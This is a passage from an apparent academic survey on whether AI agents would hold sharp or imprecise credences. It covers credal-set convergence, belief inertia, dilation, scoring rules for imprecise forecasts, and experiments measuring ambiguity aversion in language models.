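*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that selected language-model agents by wealth. The agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it and kept any reward from the task. Bankrupt agents were replaced by rewritten versions, and rich ones produced modified copies. In the best run, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent. But all the agents used the same frozen model and differed only in their prompts, and each agent's bid was fixed when it entered. Selection rewarded useful instructions without changing the model's underlying beliefs or requiring any agent to bet on a credence.

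The results may also differ when investors have strategic influence, since the market models assume that no trader affects prices by itself. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that in games where players' choices affect one another, a wrong model can spread through a population of players with the right one, because it commits its holders to behaviour that changes how their opponents respond. An AI negotiator could similarly profit from a reputation for caution, even if the caution would cost it money in an anonymous market.

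When an agent is copied many times, the choice that gives each copy the best chance of survival may not give its type the best chance. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) describes investors who all choose the portfolio that makes each most likely to survive. Because they hold the same portfolio, a bad enough downturn bankrupts them all, while some members of a more varied group of irrational investors survive. A thousand copies of a sharp AI trader with the same prior and data would face this risk. Copies that follow maximality might reduce it by choosing arbitrarily among permitted portfolios, although a developer could get the same protection by giving sharp copies different portfolios.

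## Whether accumulating evidence makes imprecise credences precise

Evidence can narrow an agent's credal set, so the agent may end up close to a single prior even if no rival or designer pushes it toward one. As its range of credences narrows, the gains it can miss shrink, so with a narrow enough range the dispute about exploitation matters little in practice. Whether the range narrows depends on which probability functions the set contains and what kind of evidence arrives.

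### How Walley's intervals narrow

The standard favourable case is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. Suppose a machine succeeds or fails on each trial, with an unknown chance of success that never changes. A sharp agent can learn this chance by starting as though it had already seen s imaginary trials, a fraction γ of them successes. After n successes in N real trials, its credence in another success is

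(γs + n) / (s + N).

Walley's credal set fixes s but includes every γ between 0 and 1. The credence therefore ranges from

n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

Before any trials, the interval runs from 0 to 1. With s = 2, six successes in eight trials narrow it to between 0.6 and 0.8. After 98 trials its width is 2/100 = 0.02, whatever the results were.

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard 2006) presents Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. Six draws produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the agent must judge the probability of red on a future draw. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary marble of each possible colour, so the answer depends on how the agent lists the colours. If the list is "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 2/8 = 0.25. If the list has eleven colours, it is 2/17, or about 0.12. Walley's model with s = 2 gives 0.125 to 0.375 for either list.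 Seamus Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) points out that Walley's set of probability functions, unlike any single function, can be indifferent to relabelling and regrouping and still converge on the true chance.

The model assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter and that the records are reliable. Suppose each entry in the log has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Walley's set includes priors that put almost all their weight on a chance of success extremely close to zero. A genuine success would be strong evidence against such a prior, but a logged success might be an error. For any finite log, the set includes priors under which every logged success is probably an error, and others under which every logged failure is, so the range stays at 0 to 1. The agent can fix this by excluding values of γ very near 0 and 1, but it then has to choose the cutoffs.

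### General conditions for convergence

Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved a more general theorem in 1990, which Stewart and Nielsen restate in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. The theorem applies to a credal set that is closed and consists of all weighted averages of finitely many probability functions, and its members must assign probability zero to the same events. If the members are updated by Bayes' rule on the same growing evidence, and this evidence eventually bears on every proposition in question, each member assigns probability 1 to their converging, meaning that the largest difference between any two members' probabilities for any proposition shrinks to zero.

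The proof extends Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about pairs of probability functions. Updating a weighted average of the original functions gives a weighted average of the updated functions, so no two members of the set can ever disagree by more than the two original functions that are furthest apart.

For the device with models of 0.2 and 0.8, whether the range of credences narrows depends on the condition about zero probabilities. Suppose the agent's weight on the 0.8 model ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so its credence in success starts between 0.26 and 0.74. Once successes outnumber failures by five, every member's odds on the 0.8 model have grown by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024, and the range is about 0.795 to 0.800. If the set instead contains the two models themselves, without weights, the condition fails and the range stays at 0.2 to 0.8. The condition fails because one model assigns probability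 1 to a long-run success rate of 20 per cent, and the other assigns it probability 0.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since no finite list of functions generates Walley's set. Stewart and Nielsen prove a similar result for evidence that makes propositions more probable without making them certain, under some extra conditions. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart find that without such conditions, two rational agents can move further apart even if they share an endless stream of evidence. Agreement among the functions in a set also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and if all the agent's models are wrong, its credences may never settle.

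### Belief inertia

If an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias, Joyce's rule of keeping every probability function that the evidence does not exclude seems to require including every value of both γ and s. Suppose the agent then sees 500 heads and 500 tails. One member of the set started with 6,000 imaginary tosses, 85 per cent of them heads, so its credence in heads is now (5,100 + 500)/7,000 = 0.8. Each member would eventually approach the truth, but the set always includes others that started with too many imaginary tosses to have done so yet. After any finite number of tosses, the set's credences in heads therefore still range from 0 to 1, which philosophers call belief inertia.

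The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an even simpler case with two rival hypotheses. Evidence multiplies the odds between them by some factor, so if the odds could be anything from zero to infinity before, they still can be afterwards.

Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that Joyce accepts this result because someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no settled view about how tosses should change their mind. For people who reject the result, Joyce mentions a possible remedy, which is to exclude priors that start too close to 0 or 1 or that rule out some range of biases. Vallinder proves that this fails, because the range after any evidence still includes the whole starting range. The stubborn member above started at 0.85, which is not extreme, and it ruled out no biases. Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio between the imaginary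 heads and tails would work, but this restricts only γ, so the same proof applies.

Bradley attributes the failure to learn to the unlimited number of imaginary tosses, s. Setting a maximum for s restores Walley's intervals and lets the agent learn, but the evidence doesn't determine what the maximum should be. Bradley suggests that it could reflect how much risk of error an agent is willing to take. For example, an agent might decide that after ten heads in ten tosses its credence in heads should be at least 0.5. Its lower probability after those tosses is 10/(10 + s), so s can be at most 10. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes constraints on the credal set as a whole, but Bradley replies that a limit on each member separately is enough here.

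Vallinder objects that any such limit goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's complaint about sharp credences. Vallinder also argues that inertia extends to almost all of an agent's beliefs. To infer from a coin's symmetry that heads has a chance of one half, an agent has to know that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference. It could learn this from physics, but its credence in every physical theory also started as a range from 0 to 1. Bradley agrees that a completely ignorant agent cannot learn but doesn't consider this a defect of credal sets, because an agent with no idea how propositions are connected has no basis for treating one as evidence about another.

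Both are partly right. An imprecise agent can learn if it starts with some assumptions about how its pieces of evidence are related, but it can't then claim that its credal set reflects only its evidence. Vallinder grants that these assumptions may be more modest than those behind a single prior.

Another remedy is to discard members that gave the evidence too low a probability. In the simplest version, the agent drops any member that gave it a probability below a fixed threshold. Vallinder points out that the result can depend on the order of the evidence and that the set can end up empty. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and the agent learns the exact sequence of ten tosses, five of them heads, all at once. No member that treats the tosses as alike can give that sequence a probability above 1/1,024, so the agent discards all such members. If the agent had learned the tosses one at a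 time, a member that gave heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss would have survived.

The agent can avoid an empty set by comparing each member with the best one. The member with 6,000 imaginary tosses assigned the actual sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails a probability more than 10¹⁰⁰ times lower than a member nearly certain that the coin was fair did. If the agent keeps only members that assigned the sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the best member did, its credence in heads ranges from about 0.47 to 0.53. This seems a sensible way for an AI to learn, though it discards members that the evidence makes improbable but does not refute.

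### Dilation and the value of information

Evidence can also widen a range. Let H again be the proposition that the stranger's next object will be toothpaste, with credences from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the bag, so every member gives heads a probability of 0.5. The agent then learns M, that the coin "matched" H, meaning that it landed heads and H is true or it landed tails and H is false. For a member that gives H a probability of p,

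P(M) = 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,
P(heads | M) = 0.5p / 0.5 = p.

The credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.8. If the agent instead learns that the coin did not match, the range is 0.2 to 0.9. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, either result would widen the credence to the whole interval. This widening is called dilation, and it never happens to an agent with sharp credences.

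Dilation is one reason a maximin agent might pay to avoid free information. Suppose it can buy a $1 ticket on heads for 40 cents. Before learning whether the coin matched, it values the ticket at 50 cents and would buy it. Afterwards, the ticket's worst expected value is 10 or 20 cents, so the agent would refuse. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 10 cents not to be told. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, note that Kadane and colleagues call such a payment "negative tuition". The statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides.

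The philosopher Roger White objects that dilation is irrational in itself. He argues that if the agent knows its credence in heads will cover the whole interval whichever answer it gets, it should have that credence already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two later belief states differ even when they cover the same range. A member that raises its credence in heads after a match lowers it after a mismatch, and its average credence over the two answers is still 0.5. M also bears on heads unless p is exactly 0.5. Someone who knew that H had a probability of 0.8, for example, should become 80 per cent confident of heads on learning of a match.

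Stewart and Nielsen's measure of overall disagreement supports this reply. Before the agent learns anything, the probabilities that members of its set assign to H differ by up to 0.7. After it learns M, the largest disagreement about any proposition is still 0.7, but the probabilities for heads now differ by that much too. In other examples, however, the largest disagreement grows whatever the agent learns. A set can therefore become less precise in the short run even if it is certain to converge eventually.

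These replies make dilation reasonable as a change of belief, but the agent still loses 10 cents. It can avoid the loss by deciding in advance to buy the ticket whatever it hears, as in the earlier case of paying not to see which bet a coin had picked. Good's theorem also applies to each member separately, so an agent acting on any single member throughout would not pay to avoid the information.

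### Processes that change and events that are rare

Walley's interval narrows because every trial concerns the same unchanging chance. If the chance drifts, old results stop being useful. An AI that treats only the last 18 trials as relevant to the next one has an interval of width 2/20 = 0.1, however many trials it has observed.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a model of such cases in 2007. As Lanzani describes it in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, the agent tries to learn a fixed parameter, but each value of the parameter allows a set of possible chances, and a different one may apply in each period. The agent keeps only the combinations of a prior and a history of chances that make the data at least a certain fraction as likely as the best combination does. It then follows maximin expected utility.

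For example, suppose a device's underlying success rate is either 0.3 or 0.7, but the true chance on any trial may be up to 0.1 higher or lower for reasons nobody understands. The chance of success on the next trial is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent then sees 68 successes in 100 trials. Even if each rate is paired with its most favourable chance on every trial, 0.3 makes these results 2³⁶ times less likely than 0.7 does, so the agent discards 0.3. Its range for the next trial narrows to 0.6 to 0.8 and stays there, because no amount of data about past deviations can rule out a deviation of up to 0.1 on the next trial.

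A sharp agent would reply that 68 successes in 100 trials are a good reason to pay 65 cents for a $1 ticket on the next success. If the deviations follow a stable pattern, the sharp agent is right, and the imprecise agent misses a profit by refusing. Refusing makes sense only if the deviations might change in ways that past frequencies don't reveal, which could happen if, for example, a competitor controlled them.

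Even a narrow interval can matter a great deal when a rare event would be very costly. If a kind of disaster has not occurred in 98 years of records, Walley's model with s = 2 gives it a probability between 0 and 0.02 for next year. This interval is as narrow as the one for the machine after 98 trials, but it means that full insurance against a $1 billion loss could be worth anything from nothing to $20 million.

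### When more data make an agent more cautious

Lanzani's own model concerns an agent that suspects all its models are wrong. The agent has exact weights on its models and updates them by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't fully trust any of them. It values an option under a model q at

the minimum over p of E_p[u] + R(p‖q)/λ,

where R is relative entropy, and then averages these values using its weights. In effect, it considers the worst alternative to each model, with a penalty for alternatives that are far from the model. The larger λ is, the smaller the penalty and the more cautious the agent.

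Lanzani's new step is to make λ depend on the agent's record. It is proportional to how much worse, on average per observation, the best model on the agent's list has explained the data than the best alternative outside the list.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's two models put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.7. Like the Bayesian investor, the agent settles on 0.4. Its average misfit stays at about 0.0204 per toss however much data it collects. If that misfit corresponds to λ = 1, the agent will pay at most 29 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and sell one for no less than 52 cents. If the true chance of heads had been 0.4, the misfit would have shrunk toward zero and both prices would have approached 40 cents. More data therefore close the gap between the prices only if one of the models is right.

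Lanzani proves that if an agent makes its caution proportional to average misfit, with a suitable constant, its long-run average payoff is at least close to what it could have guaranteed itself, and it gives up almost nothing when its models are nearly right. Rules that react much more weakly or much more strongly to misfit lack one of these properties in some problems. If an agent with wrong models reacts too weakly and settles on one action, it eventually acts like an expected utility maximiser that trusts the closest wrong model, and if it reacts too strongly, it eventually follows maximin over almost everything its models allow.

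The agent may also never settle. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, a central bank follows a conservative policy, and its models explain the results well. The bank becomes more confident and tries a more aggressive policy. Its models explain those results badly, so it becomes cautious again.

### Which questions a data-rich AI would become precise about

An AI with plenty of data would have nearly precise credences about stable, repeated events with reliable records, provided there was a limit on how slowly the priors in its credal set responded to data. If an insurer's AI had records of 100,000 similar motor policies, its interval for the chance of a claim would be only 0.00002 wide under Walley's model with s = 2. It would quote almost the same price as an agent with sharp credences and the same records.

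The same AI could remain imprecise about how such events combine. Suppose separate records show that each of two suppliers fails to deliver in 10 per cent of months, but no record covers both. The probability that both fail in the same month could be anything from 0, if their failures never coincide, to 0.1, if they always do. It is 0.01 if the failures are independent, but the records don't show whether they are. Collecting more data on each supplier separately would not narrow this range.

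The AI's credences would also stay imprecise about processes that change faster than it can learn, and about unprecedented events such as a pause in AI development. The AI could compare such a pause with pauses in other technologies, but it would have to judge how similar they were, and those judgments can differ as much as the original arguments did. An agent with sharp credences would have just as little evidence, and its exact credence would still depend heavily on its prior.

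## Whether training on forecasting losses produces sharp beliefs

Developers train language models by scoring their predictions of text and adjusting the models to improve the score. If the score favoured agents with a single prior, training could make an AI's credences sharp even where it has little evidence.

### Log loss and the output layer

The usual score is log loss, also known as cross-entropy. A forecaster that gives H a probability of q loses −ln q if H is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false, so lower is better. If the forecaster's credence in H is p, its expected loss is

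−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p. A scoring rule is proper if a sharp forecaster never expects to do better by misreporting its credence, and strictly proper if the forecaster always expects to do worse. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

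A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output layer computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates each number and divides each exponential by their sum. The results are positive and add up to 1, so the model always outputs exactly one probability distribution. An untrained network with random weights does this too, so training determines only which distribution the model outputs.

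*Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2025) explains that when each text comes from one of many possible sources, the distribution with the lowest loss is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by how probable each source is given the text so far. If each text records trials of the device whose success rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, for example, the best predictions are those of an agent that averages the two models. The losses on successive tokens add up to −ln of the probability that the model gave the whole text. Training therefore rewards a good joint distribution over entire texts, which a model can achieve only by weighing the possible sources correctly, at least implicitly.

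Real networks only approximate this ideal. Gagnon and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences for which they could compute the best possible prediction. The networks predicted the first few symbols almost perfectly, then did worst while many sources were still possible, and improved again as the source became clear. Larger networks had the same weakness. The networks still produced a single distribution for each prediction, but these distributions differed from those of an ideal Bayesian.

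### From predicting text to believing H

A model's probability for the next word is not a credence in what the word describes. When a user asks whether H is true, the model may give "yes" a probability of 0.7 because 70 per cent of similar texts continue that way. When a user asks how likely H is, the model may give a probability of 0.9 to the answer "somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent". A sharp distribution over text can therefore express an imprecise opinion about H.

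Similarly, a model can assign exact probabilities to its outputs without the agent built on it choosing as if it had a sharp credence. Suppose the agent responds to each of Elga's two bets by generating "accept" or "refuse", each with probability 0.5 regardless of what it did before. A quarter of the time, it refuses both bets and misses the sure $5 it would get from accepting both, which no agent that maximises expected utility with a sharp credence would do.

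Log loss on text rewards a model for predicting how people respond to such offers, so it does not penalise this behaviour. If most writers in the training data prefer known odds, as in Ellsberg's experiment, the model with the lowest loss will predict that preference, and an agent that acts on those predictions will also prefer known odds.

### How a set disappears from a score

Suppose a forecaster has credences in H from 0.2 to 0.6 and must report one number. If it minimises its worst-case expected log loss, it reports 0.5. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.693, whether or not H is true, so the expected loss is the same under every credence in the range. A lower report has a higher expected loss under a credence of 0.6 (0.754 for a report of 0.4, for example), and a higher report has a higher expected loss under a credence of 0.2.

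A worst-case forecaster with credences from 0.2 to 0.6 reports 0.5, as do a sharp forecaster with a credence of 0.5 and a worst-case forecaster with credences from 0 to 1. The score depends only on the report and the outcome, so all three get the same score. Under maximality, the forecaster with credences from 0.2 to 0.6 may report any number in that range, so a single report again does not reveal the range.

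Repeated questions do put some pressure on what the forecaster reports. Suppose it answers thousands of similar questions, each time with the same credal set, and H turns out true in 30 per cent of them. Reporting 0.5 gives an average log loss of 0.693 per question, while reporting 0.3 would give 0.611, so training would push the report toward 0.3. It could do so by narrowing the set, or by keeping the set and changing how the forecaster turns it into a number, and both changes would give the same loss.

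### Why a score cannot reward an honest set

Developers could instead ask the forecaster to report its whole set, but they would need a score that rewards honest reports. Several theorems show limits on what such a score can do.

Suppose sharp reports still receive log loss, and a forecaster can also report "0.2 to 0.6". The scoring rule must assign this range one loss if H is true and another if H is false. For simplicity, let the two be equal. A sharp report of 0.5 receives a loss of about 0.693 whether or not H is true. If the range receives a higher loss, such as 0.8, it always does worse than 0.5, so nobody should report it. If it receives a lower loss, such as 0.6, it always does better than 0.5, so a forecaster with a sharp credence of 0.5 will dishonestly report the range. If the range and 0.5 receive the same loss, an imprecise forecaster has no incentive to report the range instead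 of 0.5. Unequal losses lead to the same three cases, although the sharp report to compare may no longer be 0.5.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that when forecasters report lower and upper probabilities, no strictly proper score can be a single real number. The theorem assumes that the score depends only on the report and the truth, and that it varies continuously with the report. The later journal version, *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* (2012), describes a strictly proper score that is lexicographic, meaning that it has more than one component and a later component matters only when earlier ones tie.

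In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a slightly more general version of the theorem and apply it to Joyce, who holds both that credences should aim at accuracy and that thin evidence calls for imprecision. Joyce would give up the assumption that a single number measures accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead give up strictness, so that agents need only regard their own credences as at least as accurate as any alternative. Schoenfield argued in 2017 that, under plausible constraints on measures of accuracy, someone who cares only about accuracy cannot be required to have imprecise credences. Her argument is a problem for accuracy-based defenses of imprecision, but defenders such as DiGiovanni rely instead on a norm against arbitrary belief.

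*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that a scoring rule can make honesty look at least as good as any other report under every member of the forecaster's set only if it gives all reports the same score. Suppose a forecaster's credences in H run from 0 to 1. One member of the set is certain of H, so if H is true, the report "0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other. Another is certain that H is false, so the same must hold if H is false. Anyone could then get the top score by claiming total ignorance. To remove the incentive to lie, every other report must always score just as well, and forecasters then have no reason to find out anything.

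The philosopher Jason Konek accepts that scores for imprecise credences must work differently. As Singh and colleagues describe them, Konek's rules suit forecasters who follow the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks reports by a weighted average of their worst and best expected scores. Some of these rules favour imprecise credences. But if sharp reports still receive log loss, a score can give forecasters with imprecise credences a reason to report "0.2 to 0.6" only if it also gives some forecaster with a sharp credence a reason to report that range. A model trained on such a score might learn to report a range for a fair coin even when its credence in heads is exactly 0.5.

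### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

As a less ambitious alternative to credal sets, many machine-learning researchers have tried training a network to output a second-order distribution, which gives a weight to every possible probability of an outcome. A wide distribution is supposed to show that the network has seen little relevant data.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) found that the standard ways of training such networks do not encourage weights that accurately represent uncertainty. One method draws a probability from the network's distribution, scores it with log loss and averages over the draws. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. A Bayesian who started with equal credence in every bias would still be quite unsure of the chance of heads, and their second-order distribution would have an average loss of 0.717 per toss on these data. Certainty that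 the chance is 0.6 would have a loss of only 0.673. Because log loss is convex, spreading weight around an average always gives a higher loss than putting all the weight on the average. The network therefore minimizes its loss by putting all the weight on one probability after any number of tosses.

Designers often add a penalty for overconfidence, but its size then determines how uncertain the network appears. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin, using the Brier score, and measured the spread of the distribution with the lowest total loss. On their scale, 0 means certainty about one value, and roughly 10 means equal weight on all values.

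| Weight on the penalty | Spread after 10 tosses | Spread after 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.9 |

A coin that landed heads only 5 per cent of the time gave almost the same figures after 100,000 tosses. With a small penalty, the network's output indicates certainty after ten tosses, and with a large one it still indicates uncertainty after 100,000.

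Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that no choice of loss would solve the problem. They state a theorem that a second-order loss cannot be proper if it meets either of two conditions, which do not cover every possible loss. The theorem as stated is too strong, because applying the Brier score to the network's average prediction of a yes-or-no outcome meets the first condition and is proper. But a simple argument shows that no second-order loss can be strictly proper. When a score compares a report with one outcome, the expected score for any given report depends only on the forecaster's average probability. An agent that knows the device succeeds half the time and one that gives equal weight to success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 therefore expect the same score from any given report, so the score cannot make each of them strictly prefer a different report.

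Scoring several outcomes together avoids this problem. The agent that is unsure of the success rate assigns a higher probability to two successes in a row than the other agent does, so the two agents receive different log losses on pairs of trials. Language models are trained on long sequences, so their training rewards getting such weights right. However, it rewards only exact weights, and a model gains nothing by declining to assign them.

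In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) tested a popular family of second-order methods. Their standard was how much an ordinary network's predictions varied when it was retrained on 100 fresh datasets of the same size. An accurate second-order network should show about that much uncertainty. Without a penalty, one type of network showed almost no uncertainty, while another could give very different answers when retrained on the same data. Adding penalties made the results more stable, but they still did not match the standard, especially for inputs unlike the training data.

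Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty acts as an uncertainty budget, which fixes the total uncertainty across the training examples. The network can still learn to assign more of it to some examples than to others. This may be why such methods are good at flagging unusual inputs even though their uncertainty estimates have no absolute meaning. An AI that used them could tell that one question was less familiar than another without having a trustworthy range of credences for either.

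### Random weights and rewards for abstaining

Singh and colleagues propose a way around the impossibility results that brings in whoever will use the forecast. Suppose the forecaster reports a lower and an upper probability for H. The user then draws a number λ at random between 0 and 1, acts on

(1 − λ) × lower + λ × upper,

and scores the forecaster by the log loss of that number. The forecaster knows how the user will draw λ but not which value will come up. If it evaluates each possible draw by combining its own credences with the same λ, honesty is the only best policy. With credences from 0.2 to 0.6, it wants the user to act on 0.3 when λ is 0.25 and on 0.5 when λ is 0.75, and only an honest report achieves both.

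The scheme depends on the forecaster adopting the user's weights in this way. If λ is equally likely to take any value, an honest report of 0.2 to 0.6 has an average loss of 0.96 if H is true and 0.53 if it is false. Reporting exactly 0.4 for both ends lowers these losses to 0.92 and 0.51, so a forecaster that judges the score by its own credences would make the sharp report. Ordinary training would favour it too, because training lowers the average loss on actual outcomes, which does not require evaluating each draw of λ with different credences. Singh and colleagues leave the application to machine learning for future work, and this incentive towards sharp reports looks like a serious obstacle to it.

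Rewarding an AI for abstaining is simpler, but abstention is poor evidence of a credal set. Suppose a forecaster can decline to answer and take a fixed penalty of 0.65. A worst-case forecaster with credences from 0.2 to 0.6 declines, because its best report has a worst-case expected loss of 0.693, but a forecaster with a sharp credence of 0.5 also declines. In a market, paying a trader five cents for declining creates a no-trade interval even if its credence is sharp. With a credence of 0.4 in H, it will neither buy nor sell a $1 ticket on H at prices between 35 and 45 cents.

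### Agents trained to avoid or seek ambiguity

Training on rewards affects choices directly, and it is the clearest way to produce sharp behaviour through training. In meta-training, an agent with a memory practises on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022), the best agent under standard meta-training behaves exactly like a Bayesian whose prior matches the mix of training tasks, and it is neutral toward ambiguity. An agent that practised on thousands of pairs of bets like Elga's, with dollars as its reward, would learn never to refuse both bets in a pair.

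Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the method to produce agents that respond to ambiguity. They first trained 20 agents to choose between urns of marbles, where green marbles paid 1, white ones paid nothing and red ones cost 1. The agents agreed about familiar urns but disagreed about urns containing a colour they had never seen. Another agent, the meta-policy, then learned to choose using only the average and spread of the 20 agents' estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the 20 agents.

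When the meta-policy had lost money on blue marbles, it learned to avoid disagreement among the 20 agents, and it then tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles, which neither it nor the agents had seen before. When it had made good money on blue marbles, it tended to choose the urns with yellow marbles. The same approach worked in a small simulated room where an agent moved around collecting marbles. The cautious version picked up fewer unfamiliar marbles, but also slightly fewer of the good green ones.

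The 20 agents function as a credal set, and Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the meta-policy could also learn a default action, such as stopping, when the agents disagree. Training can produce an AI that behaves differently when its models conflict. But the meta-policy still maximises average reward over its training tasks, and a sharp agent that had learned "unfamiliar marbles usually cost money" would also avoid the yellow ones.

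Ellsberg's method could separate the two explanations. An experimenter would offer one bet that wins if yellow marbles are good and another that wins if they are bad. The sharp pessimist should take the second bet, while an ambiguity-averse agent might refuse both. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not run this test, so their results are better evidence of learned caution about novelty than of imprecise belief. Gagnon and colleagues cite this work as a direction for language models, but they still aim for the single averaged prediction in their own method.

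### How far the pressure extends

Training on forecasting losses pushes an AI toward sharp reports. It pushes toward sharp beliefs only in the limited sense that predicting text well requires something close to a single joint distribution over the kinds of text the model trains on. The loss doesn't require an agent built on that model to have a single credence in H or to act on it.

Developers can supply the missing step by building a program that acts on the model's reported probabilities. A trading program might query a model for the probability of H and buy a ticket that pays $1 if H is true whenever that probability exceeds the price. The program then acts on a single number for each ticket, even if the model would have given a range when prompted for one. Its purchases may still not fit a single prior. If the model outputs 0.45 for H and 0.65 for not-H in separate conversations, the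 program could pay nearly $1.10 for two tickets that together pay $1.

On questions that have known answers and resemble those in the AI's training, further training would bring both numbers closer to the observed frequencies, and so closer to adding up to 1. Questions about the long-run effects of a pause in AI development have no outcomes to score against, so the AI's answers depend on how its training on other questions generalises. Those answers could be exact numbers that aren't consistent with any single prior.

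## What has been measured in trained AI systems

Researchers have tested whether language models avoid bets with unknown odds, and whether a model's answers to related questions could all come from one prior. A model can fail either test without having imprecise beliefs. It might be repeating a habit learned from human text, answering somewhat randomly, or reacting to irrelevant differences in wording.

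### Choices between known and unknown urns

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models a two-colour version of Ellsberg's problem. Urn C holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn U holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. The model chooses an urn to draw from, with a $20 prize if the ball is red, then chooses again with a $20 prize if the ball is black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times and chose urn C for both prizes every time.

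Bini and colleagues count this as a departure from expected utility theory, but an agent with a sharp credence could do the same. If its credence in red from urn U is exactly 0.5, every bet is worth $10 and it may break the ties in favour of urn C. A prize of $21 on urn U would rule out this explanation, because choosing urn C for both colours would then require a credence in red that is both below 0.476 and above 0.524, which is impossible.

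Bini and colleagues also compared these four models with smaller and older ones from the same companies, pooling six questions about preferences. The large, advanced models gave the answer consistent with expected utility theory 23 percentage points less often than the older models and 33 points less often than the smaller ones. On ten questions about probability and statistics, they were correct more often, by 41 points over the older models and 24 over the smaller ones. The six preference questions also cover loss aversion, framing and impatience, so the pooled figures don't show that ambiguity aversion itself grows with size. They do fit the idea of a learned habit, since the models' reasoning about probability improved while their preferences became more human. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible.

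Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ran a similar test on smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The model could draw from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio, and it won a prize if the ball was red. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Risk aversion doesn't explain this for Qwen3-4B, which came close to maximising expected value when it knew the probabilities. But because only red won, a model with a sharp credence of 0.4 in drawing red from the unknown urn would make the same choice.

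Other results from the same experiments suggest that habit or wording influenced the models' choices. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral about ambiguity. When Tak and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity in a direction associated with sadness, it chose the unknown urn more often. Sadness is not evidence about the balls, so a change in learned behaviour explains this better than a change in beliefs.

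They also asked for buying and selling prices for everyday items such as a mug and an umbrella. An imprecise agent's buying price would be lower than its selling price, though such a gap is weak evidence of imprecision at best. Here the buying price was higher. Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 on average but sell for $5.17, so a trader could sell it an item, buy the item back and keep $2.72. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may default to "fair" prices when they sell.

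### Fitting a model of choice to the answers

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. The method assumes the agent chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the option's expected utility. If α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. If two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, the agent picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when α is 10 and 99 per cent when α is 50.

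Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, one with insurance claims and one with Ellsberg-style urns. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The choices were weak evidence about the models' beliefs, because different pairs of beliefs and utilities fit the choices about equally well.

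Helzner says the urn experiment is not a test of ambiguity aversion, and that theories like Levi's fall outside the method because they don't rank options by a single number. This limits what a low α can show, because an agent that had a credal set and chose arbitrarily among the permitted options would probably look, under this method, like a sharp agent that makes many mistakes.

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied odds described in words. Seven models first chose between lotteries with exact probabilities, then between a known chance of a prize and a chance described by a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely". Wang and colleagues assigned each phrase the known probability at which a model picked the two options equally often. They then replaced the probabilities in the original lotteries with phrases that had been assigned matching values.

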